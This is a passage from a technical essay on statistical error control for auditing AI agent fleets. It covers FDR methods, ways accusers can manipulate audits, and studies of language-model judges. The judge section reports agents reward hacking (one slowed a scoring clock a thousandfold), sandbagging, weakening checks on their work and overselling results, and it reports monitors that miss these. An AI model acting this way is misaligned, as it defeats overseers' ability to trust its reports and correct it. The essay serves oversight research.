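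Fischer and colleagues defend the one-way rule by arguing that people act on rejections, whereas a failure to reject only means that the evidence was insufficient. This argument applies to an audit as long as the auditor says "not accused so far". It doesn't apply if the auditor issues certificates of compliance, because a later accusation would mean withdrawing a certificate that customers had relied on.

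There is also an online BH for p-values. When the p-values are independent or positively dependent, it keeps the FDR at or below 5% at any time fixed in advance. If the auditor chooses when to stop after seeing the results, the limit rises to about 20%. Under arbitrary dependence, it gives no guarantee in an endless stream.

Batching is a compromise between deciding on each agent immediately and leaving every decision open. The auditor considers the p-values of a group of agents together before making final decisions. This can increase power, but a deviating agent keeps running until its batch closes. Rebjock and colleagues consider this delay undesirable for detecting anomalies as they happen. A related method gives each test its own deadline, so the auditor could decide quickly about agents that move money and wait longer for agents that draft newsletters.

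### Tests that overlap in time

So far, each test has ended before the next began. In practice, an auditor watches hundreds of agents at once, and an agent that joined in March may produce enough evidence for a decision before one that joined in January. Xu and Ramdas call this setting doubly sequential, because both the agents and the data on each agent arrive over time.

E-LOND can handle overlapping tests with a small change. The auditor assigns γₜ when an agent's test starts and counts the earlier accusations, R, when the test ends. The proof still works because the list of accused agents contains at least R + 1 names once the new one is added. But the stopping time now depends on other agents' results, so the e-processes have to be global, as for stopped e-BH.

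Overlapping tests are also likely to be dependent. LORD*, a method that uses p-values, handles this by ignoring the outcomes of any tests that may be related to the current one. Xu and Ramdas compared it with e-LOND on streams of 1,000 tests, where each test could depend on others up to L places away. LORD* was more powerful when L was small, but as L grew it had fewer past accusations to draw on, and e-LOND overtook it once L reached 150 or 250, depending on the size of the real effects.

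### Forgetting old accusations

An FDR guarantee over the whole stream weights accusations from last week and from years ago equally. Suppose a bad release produces 400 deviators, the auditor catches them all, and the operator fixes the fault. The auditor could then accuse 20 innocent agents in a row, and the overall false share would still be below 5%. Ramdas and colleagues call this piggybacking and propose an FDR with decaying memory, in which an accusation made s tests ago counts as δˢ. With δ = 0.999, an accusation counts half as much after about 690 tests.

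Under this measure, wealth from old accusations fades too, which makes alpha-death more likely. Ramdas and colleagues suggest that the auditor stop testing when test levels get too low, wait for past results to fade, and then start again with a full budget. Rebjock and colleagues object that the auditor could not accuse even a blatantly deviating agent during the pause, and that there is no proof that the FDR is still controlled after the restart.

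Their alternative keeps the test levels above a fixed minimum. It controls a smoothed version of the decaying FDR, which adds a constant η to the denominator. If the auditor uses the same level for every test, the discounted sum of the levels is at most that level divided by 1 − δ, so a constant level of αη(1 − δ) always meets the target. With α = 5%, η = 1 and δ = 0.999, this level is 0.00005, about 1,600 times the level that e-LOND gives the 1,000th test when there have been no earlier accusations.

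The floor also lets false accusations continue indefinitely. In a stream with no deviators, an auditor using it would falsely accuse about one in every 20,000 agents. Decaying memory suits an auditor whose recent alerts go to an investigation team, but not one who keeps a permanent public register of accused agents.

### Agents that change after an honest start

An agent may follow its policy for months and then deviate after an update or a change of instructions. An e-process that starts on the first day detects this slowly because its value shrinks while the agent complies. In the bet on a 6% skip rate, an agent that skips 2% typically reduces the auditor's stake from 1 to about 0.000000006 over 1,000 sessions. If the agent then starts skipping 6%, the stake takes about 700 more sessions to return to 1.

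Change detection avoids this by starting a new bet at every session. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic begins at zero and adds a fresh dollar before each session:

Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × Lₜ

where Lₜ is the factor from the earlier bet, 3 for a skip and about 0.959 otherwise. The dollar placed on the day of the change carries no losses from the honest period. But the auditor has now put in t dollars by session t, so for an innocent agent M can average as much as t instead of 1. A process whose average grows no faster than this is an e-detector.

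Detectors of this kind eventually raise a false alarm even if no agent ever changes. The traditional measure of their quality is the average run length, the expected time to the first alarm when nothing has changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that a finite average run length is incompatible with FDR control at every stopping time, because the auditor can choose to stop at the first alarm. If no agent ever changes, every agent flagged at that point is a false discovery, so the FDR is 100%. A longer average run length delays the first alarm but does not lower this FDR.

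Under ordinary FDR control, the chance of ever raising an alarm in an unchanged fleet has to stay below α, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains. The review describes procedures that meet this requirement with thresholds that rise over time, so changes that come late can take very long to detect.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead divide the FDR by the expected length of monitoring, a ratio they call error over patience. Their procedure, e-d-BH, applies e-BH at level α to the detectors' current values. The FDR at any stopping time is then at most α times the expected number of rounds. An auditor who wants an FDR of at most 5% over 2,000 rounds, with one session per agent in each round, sets α to 0.05/2,000. With the same α, the bound rises to 50% over 20,000 rounds.

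They also describe an e-process that keeps the ordinary FDR guarantee. It divides a total weight of 1 among all the sessions at which a change could start, giving 1/(j(j + 1)) to session j. The table compares the methods for an agent that starts skipping 6% of confirmations after 1,000 honest sessions, in a fleet of 10,000 where 80 agents are on the list. Each delay is roughly how long it takes for the evidence gathered after the change to be enough by itself.

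| Method | Sessions from change to accusation (about) | Limit on the FDR |
|---|---|---|
| One bet from the first session | 1,000 | 5% at any stopping time |
| One dollar split over starting times | 810 | 5% at any stopping time |
| e-d-BH, set for 2,000 rounds | 580 | 5% if monitoring lasts at most 2,000 rounds on average |

The delay for e-d-BH is the same whether the agent changes after 100 sessions or 1,000.

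In simulations, Dandapanthula and Ramdas monitored 100 streams of normally distributed data for 400 rounds. In some runs nothing changed, while in others the means of 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation at round 101.

| Method | Chance of a false alarm when nothing changes | Rounds to identify 80% of the changed streams |
|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors, no correction for the number of streams | 97% | 68 |
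| SHEREF, which controls the FDR at each fixed time | 5.9% | 68 |
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 77 |
| The same detectors with a Bonferroni threshold | 3.1% | 112 |

Another method with only a fixed-time guarantee, which applies BH to p-values from bounded detectors, did far worse. Its FDR was 91% when the auditor stopped at the first alarm in an unchanged fleet. Auditors who act as soon as the method flags an agent are stopping this way.

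Pooling evidence across agents usually lets an auditor detect sooner that something in the fleet has changed, but to name an agent, the auditor needs enough evidence from that agent's own record. For independent normal streams, Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that when α is very small, no procedure with the same error guarantee can have a substantially shorter worst-case delay than e-d-BH.

As with stopped e-BH, the guarantee for e-d-BH covers only the list at the moment the auditor stops, so it doesn't cover an auditor who permanently suspends each agent as soon as it appears on the list. The method also allows only one change per agent, so it has no guarantee for an agent that deviates for a week, returns to its policy and later deviates again.

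## Selective reporting, several accusers and manipulated families

The procedures so far assume that readers of the findings know which tests produced them. An accuser can violate that assumption without falsifying any records, by publishing only some results or by choosing which agents to test together. Zhang writes that "evidence is interpreted relative to the search that produced it". Accusers may also report selectively without meaning to. Lindon, of Netflix, points out that AI agents running experiments do so because they optimise for finding an answer.

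### The best of 20 tests

Suppose an accuser tests 20 innocent agents and publishes only the smallest p-value. Each test is valid, but the chance that the smallest of 20 independent p-values is 0.05 or less is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The same arithmetic applies to an accuser who tests one innocent agent against 20 separate claims. Multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, which is the Bonferroni correction again, accounts for this selection.

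E-values fail in the same way. For an innocent agent, a bet that pays 20 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise averages 1, so its payoff is an e-value. The largest of 20 such independent e-values is 20 in 64% of cases, so it averages 12.8 and is not an e-value. But the largest of K e-values can't exceed their sum, and the sum averages at most K if all the agents are innocent. The largest divided by K therefore averages at most 1, however the tests depend on one another.

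The agent that skipped confirmation in 12 of 200 sessions had an e-value of 210. If it was the worst of 20 agents, the corrected e-value is 10.5, which is too low for an accusation at the 5% level. A reader who doesn't know how many tests the accuser ran (K) can still work out how many would make the evidence too weak. Here the e-value is strong enough if the accuser ran at most 10 tests, and the p-value of 0.0008 is strong enough if they ran at most about 60.

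When all K tests concern one agent, the accuser can do slightly better by reporting the average of the e-values instead of the largest divided by K, since the average is never smaller. According to Vovk and Wang (2019), in *Confidence and discoveries with e-values*, averaging is essentially the only symmetric way to merge e-values whose dependence is unknown. However, it requires the accuser to disclose the tests that found nothing.

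*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that error control should apply to each hypothesis a researcher formally reports, not to the larger family it came from. That is reasonable if the accuser would have reported on this agent whatever the test showed. But if the accuser chose the agent because of its result, the unreported tests matter, because an accuser who tests 20 innocent agents at the 5% level will find at least one "significant" case 64% of the time.

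### One vendor's agents from a longer list

Publishing part of an FDR-controlled list is another form of selection. Suppose vendor A runs 1,000 of the 10,000 agents, including all 100 deviators, and vendor B runs the other 9,000, all innocent. The auditor applies BH at 5% and accuses 80 agents, about 4 of them innocent. Because most of the innocent agents belong to B, three or four of the accused agents are B's, and all of those are innocent.

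A competitor of B now publishes only those names. It can truthfully say that they come from an audit with an FDR of 5%, yet every agent named is innocent. About 97% of such audits would give the competitor at least one name to publish. If the auditor had tested B's agents as a separate family, at most 5% of audits would have done so.

The guarantee covers the whole list because the 76 deviators offset the 4 mistakes, but the competitor has removed those deviators. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (Goeman, de Heide and Solari, 2025) gives a common example from biology, where researchers discard the significant findings with small estimated effects and keep the rest. Even keeping only the strongest findings on a BH list weakens the guarantee if the researcher decides how many to keep after seeing them. For instance, if an innocent agent happened to rank first,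 an accuser could report only that agent.

E-values can be used to shorten a list safely. The limit on the false share in the e-BH proof doesn't depend on which agents are listed, so it holds simultaneously for every list that qualifies, even one chosen afterwards. A list qualifies if all its members reach the e-BH threshold for a list of that length in the whole fleet. To publish five of vendor B's agents from the fleet of 10,000, the competitor would need an e-value of at least 40,000 for each, compared with 2,500 for a list of 80.

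Goeman and colleagues extend this to closed procedures and determine exactly which shorter lists keep the guarantee. Their result implies that the agents the auditor could have accused individually form a list with familywise error control at the same level. An auditor can therefore switch from FDR control to this stricter standard after seeing the results, if the evidence is strong enough.

### A hundred careful auditors

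Suppose 100 auditors each examine the running fleet, using separate sessions, and each controls the FDR at 5%. Every auditor catches 80 of the 100 deviators and accuses 4 innocent agents. A website then combines their lists.

| Lists combined | Deviators named | Innocent agents named | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 29% |
| 100 | 100 | 392 | 80% |

The auditors keep finding the same deviators, but they wrongly accuse different innocent agents. The same pattern appeared when the auditor turned flagged sessions into a list of agents, because the correct flags were concentrated on the same deviators while the false flags were spread across different innocent agents.

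Counting how many lists each agent is on would help a lot. A typical deviator is on about 80 of them. If the auditors' errors are independent, about eight innocent agents are on two or more lists, and there is only about a 10% chance that at least one innocent agent is on three. But auditors who use the same language model to label sessions may all accuse the same innocent agents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among auditors whose errors are independent.

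The count also means little if auditors publish only when they find something. In a fleet with no deviators, about 5 of the 100 auditors would accuse at least one agent, and all their accusations would be false. Readers would see only those audits, each with an FDR of 5%, and would not know about the other 95.

Combining auditors' evidence is better than combining their verdicts. For example, three auditors of one agent might get e-values of 30, 0.5 and 0.2. If their records are independent, the e-values can be multiplied, which gives 3. If the records might be dependent, the e-values can be averaged instead, which gives 10.2. Neither result is high enough to accuse the agent, even if it is the only one under test, although the first auditor's e-value alone would have been. Both calculations have to include the auditors who found nothing.

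### Padding a family with known deviators

An accuser can also manipulate the family before the test. When an auditor applies BH at 5% to 20 innocent agents, the FDR equals the familywise error rate because the family contains no deviators. All 20 agents therefore avoid accusation in at least 95% of audits. Benjamini and Hochberg call this weak control of the familywise error rate.

Now suppose the accuser adds 380 agents that are already known to deviate, such as copies of a withdrawn version, with p-values of practically zero. BH accuses all 380, which raises the threshold for the others from 0.0025 to

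0.05 × 381/400 ≈ 0.048

Each innocent agent is back to nearly the 5% risk of an uncorrected test.

| Known deviators added | Chance of accusing at least one of the 20 | Innocent agents accused, on average | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.06 | 5% |
| 20 | 41% | 0.54 | 2.5% |
| 80 | 56% | 0.82 | 1% |
| 380 | 62% | 0.95 | 0.25% |

The FDR falls as the danger to the innocent agents rises, so an accuser could advertise the padded audit as twenty times more reliable than the honest one. The FDR in the last column is BH's level times the share of innocent agents. Ferreira and Zwinderman discuss this result, which holds when the innocent agents' p-values are independent and uniformly distributed.

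Finner and Roters noted in 2001, as *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) recounts, that an experimenter who adds one hypothesis that is nearly certain to be rejected can test the one of real interest at twice the nominal level. A false rejection then makes up only half of the rejections, so it can happen twice as often without exceeding the target false discovery rate. BH doesn't reach twice the nominal level, since with a 5% target it never flags an agent whose p-value is above 0.05.

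When most agents are guilty, an adaptive procedure can raise the testing level far above 5%. Only about 10 of the 400 p-values are above 0.5, so Storey's estimate with λ = 0.5 puts the share of innocent agents at about 5.5%, which raises the level from 5% to about 91%. The only remaining limit is the cap at λ, so the auditor accuses every agent with a p-value of 0.5 or less. This includes about half of the 20 innocent agents, but they make up less than 3% of the accused. Irizarry, Peng and Leek (2015) warn that low p-values among a test's "testing partners" can make its adjusted value as small as one likes. They consider this sensible if the set of related tests was chosen honestly, but cheating if it is done on purpose.

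After the audit, the accuser can drop the 380 deviators from the published list because they were already known. The list then contains only an innocent agent, with a claim that the FDR was 0.25%.

The best defence is to exclude from the family any agent whose deviation everyone already accepts, since there is no need to test it. Changing to e-BH doesn't help. If the family held only the 20 agents, a lone accusation would need an e-value of 400, but in the padded family an e-value of 21 is enough. The Bonferroni correction resists padding because its threshold depends only on the number of agents and becomes stricter as the accuser adds more.

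### Diluting a family with idle agents

An operator can do the reverse by registering idle agents. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 agents adds 90,000 that do almost nothing and have p-values near 1. The BH threshold for a list of 80 falls from 0.0004 to 0.00004. With 230 actions per active agent, the auditor would catch about 52 of the 100 deviators instead of 76. With 990,000 idle agents, the auditor would catch about 28.

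Storey's estimate of the share of innocent agents makes this worse. It is based on the number of p-values above 0.5, which now include those of all the idle agents, and comes out at about 190%. Unless the auditor caps the estimate at 100%, the level drops from 5% to 2.6%.

A minimum record length excludes agents whose records are too short for them ever to fail the audit. Under the claim of a 2% skip rate, for example, an agent with two sessions can't have a p-value below 0.0004. The auditor has to apply the rule without looking at the results. But an operator can get around it by giving the extra agents enough harmless work to reach the minimum.

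Weighted BH with fixed weights is a stronger defence. The auditor could base the weights on the money or the number of customers each agent handled in an earlier period. If the original 10,000 agents handled 99% of the business, each gets a weight of 9.9, because the weights must average 1 across all agents, and their threshold for a list of 80 is about 0.0004 again. The idle agents share the remaining 1% of the weight, so adding more of them changes almost nothing. An operator could still divide an agent's weight and record by splitting its work among ten copies, unless the auditor tests each configuration as one unit.

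Someone other than the accuser should set the weights, because weights make padding far more powerful. In the family of 400, the 380 known deviators need hardly any weight, since their p-values are almost zero. If the accuser gives each of them a weight of 0.01, each of the 20 innocent agents can have a weight of 19.8. The p-value threshold for the innocent agents is then about 0.99, so the audit accuses nearly all of them while keeping the FDR just under 5%. A rule against accusing any agent with a p-value above 0.05 would block this extreme version.

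### Lucia de Berk and evidence gathered after suspicion

The records in the cases above were sound. But suspicion of a person can affect what investigators look for and how they record it. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) describes the case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse who was arrested in 2001, sentenced to life imprisonment and declared innocent in 2010.

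*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describes how the evidence against de Berk was gathered. People at the hospital had gossiped for months about her childhood and personality. When a child in her care died suddenly, colleagues immediately called the death unexpected. Hospital officials then identified eight more deaths or resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious, and investigators found others at two hospitals where she had worked before. At the trial, a criminologist put the probability of so many deaths on her shifts by chance at 1 in 342 million. Critics later argued that it might have been as high as 1 in 25.

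Part of the error was arithmetic. The figure of 1 in 342 million was the product of three p-values, one for each hospital, and a product of p-values is not a p-value. If a nurse had an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 at each of ten hospitals, the product would be about 0.001. Fisher's method, which combines independent p-values correctly, gives about 1 in 1.6 million.

The rest came from the data and the model, so no formula could have corrected it. Officials already suspected de Berk when they decided which deaths were suspicious. Green and colleagues explain that investigators may search more broadly for incidents linked to a suspect than for incidents when the suspect was absent. They cite an experiment in which forensic pathologists were more likely to call a child's death a homicide if told that the mother's boyfriend, rather than the grandmother, had been looking after the child. The experiment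 also varied the child's race, and experts disagree about whether the result shows bias. But if officials label a death suspicious partly because the suspect was there, they can't use that label as evidence against the suspect.

The same thing can happen with an agent's log. Suppose an agent skips confirmation in 4 of 200 sessions, which matches its claimed rate of 2% and gives a p-value of 0.57. After a complaint, the auditor rereads the other 196 sessions and finds 8 in which the customer said "go ahead" before the agent could ask. Counting those as skips raises the total to 12 and lowers the p-value to 0.0008. If the auditor reread the whole fleet's logs the same way, many other agents would probably have extra skips too.

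There was also an innocent reason for de Berk to be present at more deaths. Her superiors rated her highly and gave her harder work. Around the same time, the hospital moved babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her type of ward. An operator may likewise give its most difficult customers to its most reliable agent.

To reduce such bias, Green and colleagues recommend temporarily withholding potentially biasing facts from some of the investigators. In an agent audit, the people or models that label sessions should receive them from across the fleet, in random order, without any sign of which agent is under suspicion. The auditor also needs to define a skip before labelling begins. The incident that first raised suspicion should not count as new evidence, since something like it was likely to happen to some agent in the fleet. Green and colleagues make the same point about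 nurses and doctors, who are so numerous that a 1 in 10 million coincidence is likely to happen to one of them somewhere.

### Committing to a plan and registering tests

An auditor can rule out many of these manipulations by writing down a plan first. The plan should name the agents, the claims, the sessions, the test, any weights, the family, the error target and the rule for stopping. To prove later that the plan hasn't changed, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character of the plan. The hash goes into a tamper-evident log, where people can add entries but can't change old ones unnoticed. The plan can stay secret until the end, so operators can't prepare for the audit.

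A hash shows only that a particular plan existed at a particular time. An accuser could have run the tests privately beforehand and written a plan to match the results. Using sessions that haven't happened yet prevents this, as does choosing sessions with a public random number drawn after the plan is committed. An accuser could also commit to 20 plans and reveal only the successful one. The log can expose this because it shows the number of entries, K, even when their contents are secret. A reader can then divide the largest e-value by K.

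This works only if the accuser can't run tests under other names. If 20 people each test one innocent agent and only the one with a striking result publishes, each can truthfully report running a single test (K = 1). A public register should therefore count all tests of the same fleet together, whoever ran them, and include those that found nothing. It can't force anyone to register a test, but customers and regulators can refuse to act on an accusation based on an unregistered one.

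A register could also apply an online procedure such as e-LOND to all its tests. This would control the FDR across all accusers but open the register to the manipulations described above. An operator could flood it with pointless tests of its own agents to lower the levels of later tests. An accuser could first register tests of 80 agents it was certain were deviators, after which e-LOND would multiply the level of the next test by 81. The register would therefore need rules about which tests to admit, and somebody independent to apply them.

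### Confirmation on fresh data

If nobody knows how an accuser chose an agent, the simplest remedy is to test that agent again on new sessions. The old results can't influence the new ones if the agent is innocent and its sessions are independent, so K no longer matters. Flagging a single agent then requires a p-value of at most 0.05 or an e-value of at least 20 on the new data alone.

With e-values, the accuser can keep the old evidence. After correction for 20 tests, the agent with 12 skips has an e-value of 10.5. If the accuser continues the bet from there, the new sessions only have to multiply it by 1.9 to reach 20. For an agent that really skips 6% of sessions, that typically takes about 25 sessions, compared with 110 from a fresh start.

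But the agent may have changed in the meantime. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined the contracts and documentation of six language model providers. None of the contracts guaranteed that a specific model would stay the same or that the provider would announce changes, and all reserved the right to change or discontinue the service. Four providers documented general model names that they redirect to newer models over time. Four offered fixed versions, but even these may not behave identically. For example, OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can change the output of the same model.

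A clean second test therefore doesn't prove that the first result was a fluke. The operator may have replaced the model, or fixed the fault after hearing of the accusation. The auditor can avoid this problem by setting aside part of the original record before looking at any of it. With 400 sessions per agent, for example, the auditor could search freely through 200 chosen at random and keep the other 200 sealed for confirmation. An agent that skips 6% of sessions would fail the sealed test at the 5% level about 92% of the time. The search is weaker, though, because it uses only half the data.

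### Bounds for any subset

Some methods let readers choose any subset of agents, for any reason, and still know how many of those agents might be innocent. Goeman and Solari published a widely used version for p-values in 2011. Vovk and Wang describe it alongside a version for e-values that is valid under any dependence.

Like closed e-BH, the e-value version tests every set of agents that might be the innocent ones. It rules a set out if the average e-value of its members is 20 or more, and the chance of wrongly ruling out the true set is at most 5%. With 95% confidence, the number of innocent agents in any subset is therefore at most the subset's largest overlap with a set that has not been ruled out. This bound holds for all subsets at once, so the reader may choose one after seeing the results.

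For example, suppose five of ten agents have e-values of 400, 300, 250, 60 and 50, and the other five have e-values of zero. At a 5% target, the e-BH list of accused agents contains the first five. The bounds for some subsets of that list are as follows.

| Agents chosen, by e-value | Innocent agents among them, at most |
|---|---|
| 400, 300, 250, 60, 50 | 2 |
| 400, 300, 250 | 0 |
| 250, 60 | 1 |
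| 60, 50 | 2 |

The agents with 60 and 50 could both be innocent, because their average with the five zeros is only 15.7. The agent with 250 can't be innocent, because its average is 41.7 even with the five zeros. A competitor who published only the two weakest names would have to admit that both accusations might be wrong.

In a large fleet, the bounds need much stronger evidence than e-BH. Suppose 80 of 10,000 agents each have an e-value of 2,500, just enough for the auditor to accuse them under e-BH, and the others have e-values near zero. The bound guarantees only that at least one of the 80 deviates. If each of the 80 had an e-value of 25,000, at most 7 could be innocent, but any given five could still all be innocent. To be sure that all 80 deviate, the auditor would need e-values of about 200,000, the threshold for accusing one agent alone. Vovk and Wang see signs that the e-value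 version does significantly better than the p-value version in some situations, but caution that the two are hard to compare.

### Making weak accusations unprofitable

An accuser who gains from successful accusations and loses nothing when they fail has an incentive to keep testing. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies the same problem in drug approval. A trial costs 10 million dollars, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth 100 million dollars, a company that knows its drug is useless loses 5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth 1 billion, the company gains 40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and an 80% chance that an effective drug passes, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

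Their solution is to charge a fee for the test and tie the reward to the evidence. Bluffing is not profitable on average if the expected reward for an ineffective drug is at most the fee. The reward divided by the fee is then an e-value, so the schemes that deter bluffing are exactly those whose reward is the fee times an e-value.

A register might charge an accuser 1,000 dollars to test an agent on 200 new sessions. It would then pay back 1,000 dollars times the e-value, up to 20,000 dollars. If the bet is on a 6% skip rate, the accuser would get back about 380 dollars on average for an innocent agent with a 2% skip rate, and about 16,000 dollars for one with a 6% skip rate. An accuser who tests 20 innocent agents in the hope of one lucky result pays 20 fees. The register doesn't need K, because the accuser has paid for every test.

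The register can also pay rewards as the evidence builds up. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows that if the party paying the fee can choose when to stop, and the reward comes at the end, the reward divided by the fee must be an e-process. Rewards paid along the way must be smaller because they can't be taken back if the evidence later weakens. For a fee of 1,000 dollars, the register could pay 5,000 dollars when the stake first reaches 10 and another 10,000 when it first reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, an innocent agent's stake reaches those levels with probability at most 1/10 and 1/20, so the expected payments are at most 500 dollars each.

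The largest gap in such a scheme is that an accuser can profit from outside it. Suppose a competitor would win business worth 1 million dollars if the register published an accusation at an e-value of 20. The 200-session test reaches that level for about 0.75% of innocent agents, so accusing an innocent agent would bring the competitor 7,500 dollars on average, far more than the 1,000-dollar fee. The register could pay no reward and publish only when the e-value is at least the competitor's gain divided by the fee, which is 1,000 in this example. But it would need to know how much the competitor stands to gain. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) traces this approach to Tetenov, who in 2016 proposed basing the approval threshold on the cost of the experiment and the benefit of approval.

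The fee deters only accusers who know or suspect that their target is innocent. Someone misled by a false rumour will still pay it, so the scheme doesn't guarantee any particular FDR. The fee may also keep out some accusers who are right. Even against an agent that skips 6% of sessions, the accuser would lose money about 8% of the time, and a small customer might not take that risk. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that cautious companies with effective drugs may stay out for the same reason.

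Payments can also give operators a reason to keep to their policies. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) design contracts for customers who can leave at any time and who worry that a provider will quietly switch them to a cheaper model. They show that payments proportional to tests based on likelihood-ratio e-values make the best use of the customer's budget. Under these contracts, a provider that secretly downgrades its model expects to earn less, even if nobody accuses it.

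## What AI auditors get wrong, and what FDR control changes

A person can't read the logs of 10,000 agents, so language models now do much of the reading. Several studies have measured how often these AI judges miss misbehaviour and how often they flag work that contains none.

### Judges tested on labelled records

In October 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a set of 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. Human reviewers had checked 2,690 of them and found that 1,014 were benign and 1,676 showed behaviour that could distort an evaluation. METR was most concerned about reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, where it deliberately performs worse than it can. It asked several models to judge how suspicious each record was, from 0 to 10. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the benign records, the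 best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

METR chose 5% because that was roughly how many false alarms its staff could handle during an evaluation. There were only about 100 natural examples of reward hacking, so the 87% detection rate could plausibly be anything from 79% to 92%. Most of the sandbagging was artificial. METR told a model to sabotage its tasks, then had another model edit any mention of that instruction out of the first model's reasoning. Real sandbagging may be much harder to spot, and METR warns that some of it may leave no trace in a single record.

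Some of the misses were blatant. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, instead slowed the scoring script's clock by a factor of 1,000. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave it a suspicion score of 0 and credited it with "valid algorithmic optimizations".

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with some of the original judges and several newer ones. At the same 5% false positive rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, according to a news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*. GPT-5 was also the best judge in METR's test, so the rise from 87% may be due more to differences between the two tests than to progress in the models.

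### From a 5% error rate to a list that is 71% false

To estimate how many alarms would be false in practice, an auditor also needs to know how common misbehaviour is. MALT can't be used to estimate this because METR went looking for suspicious records. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, used a language model to judge about 8,600 real coding sessions. Of the roughly 5,000 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion, meaning that the agent weakened checks on its work without permission. Another measure, severe overselling, counted sessions where the agent seriously misled the user about what it had achieved, and the rate was 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

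Suppose a judge with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate reads 10,000 sessions.

| Sessions with severe misbehaviour | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, as in SWE-chat | 196 | 490 | 71% |
| 0.1%, as in Transluce's own sessions | 10 | 500 | 98% |

These figures are only an illustration, because the 98% refers to reward hacking on METR's tasks and the 2% refers to other behaviour in other sessions. But the result doesn't depend much on the detection rate. With METR's original 87%, the false share in the first row would be 74%.

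To bring the false discovery rate down to 5%, the judge could raise only about 10 false alarms, a false positive rate of about 0.1%. MALT is barely large enough to set such a strict threshold. With its 1,014 reviewed benign records as reference runs, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/1,015, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could flag sessions only if at least 198 outscored every benign record. Ties make this worse, and METR reports that its judges rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. If even one benign record had scored 10, the procedure would need 395 sessions with that score, nearly twice as many as contain misbehaviour.

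A judge built to avoid false alarms can have a false positive rate far below 5%. Transluce counted misbehaviour as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, after the judge flagged a session as severe, a second model made the strongest case that the agent had done nothing wrong and then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The team reviewed the disagreements and revised the judge's instructions. In Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, the final judge found at most one severe case of monitor evasion, so it raised at most one false alarm of that kind. The SWE-chat figure of 1.9% is less certain, because if the judge wrongly flagged even 1% of those sessions, about half of its flags would be false.

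### Why a poor accuser can still measure prevalence

Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested are unsuitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate of prevalence doesn't have to say which alarms are false, only how many. If the judge's error rates are known, the auditor can subtract the expected false alarms:

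share misbehaving ≈ (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the illustration, the judge flags 6.86% of sessions, so the estimate is (0.0686 − 0.05)/(0.98 − 0.05), or 2%. With 10,000 sessions, chance variation moves the estimate by only about half a percentage point either way.

However, the estimate is sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate were actually 6%, the same formula would give about 3%. Testing a judge on 1,014 benign records measures its false positive rate only to within about 1.3 percentage points, so this error could easily be larger than the chance variation.

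Checking a random sample of the alarms by hand avoids the problem. If the auditor checks 200 of the 686 flagged sessions and finds that 57 are real, the full list contains about 196 real cases, give or take 40. Dividing by the detection rate gives a prevalence of 2%, with a margin of about 0.4 points, and the auditor doesn't need to know the false positive rate. The auditor still learns little about any particular one of the other 486 flagged sessions, each of which has about a 71% chance of being a false alarm.

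### Error rates that don't carry over

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) compared six language models as judges of reward hacking on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. Each judge estimated the probability that the agent had cheated, and the threshold for an alarm was 50%. The false positive rate ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. At those rates, 9,800 innocent sessions would produce about 216 and 3,460 false alarms, respectively.

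The judges' accuracy also varies with the kind of record. Four of them were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, where agents take many steps and use tools, than on the other datasets, and their detection rates were about 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause, but an error rate measured on short answers is a poor guide to the error rate on agents' logs.

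Judges may also mistake incompetence for cheating. METR's main results compare misbehaviour with entirely benign runs, but a real fleet also contains agents that try honestly and fail. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether judges could tell the difference. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders it had marked complete. It could cheat by dropping difficult orders or by marking them complete without evidence. The runs included 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures.

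| Judge | Cheating caught, out of 14 | Honest failures flagged, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, no language model | 14 | 1 |

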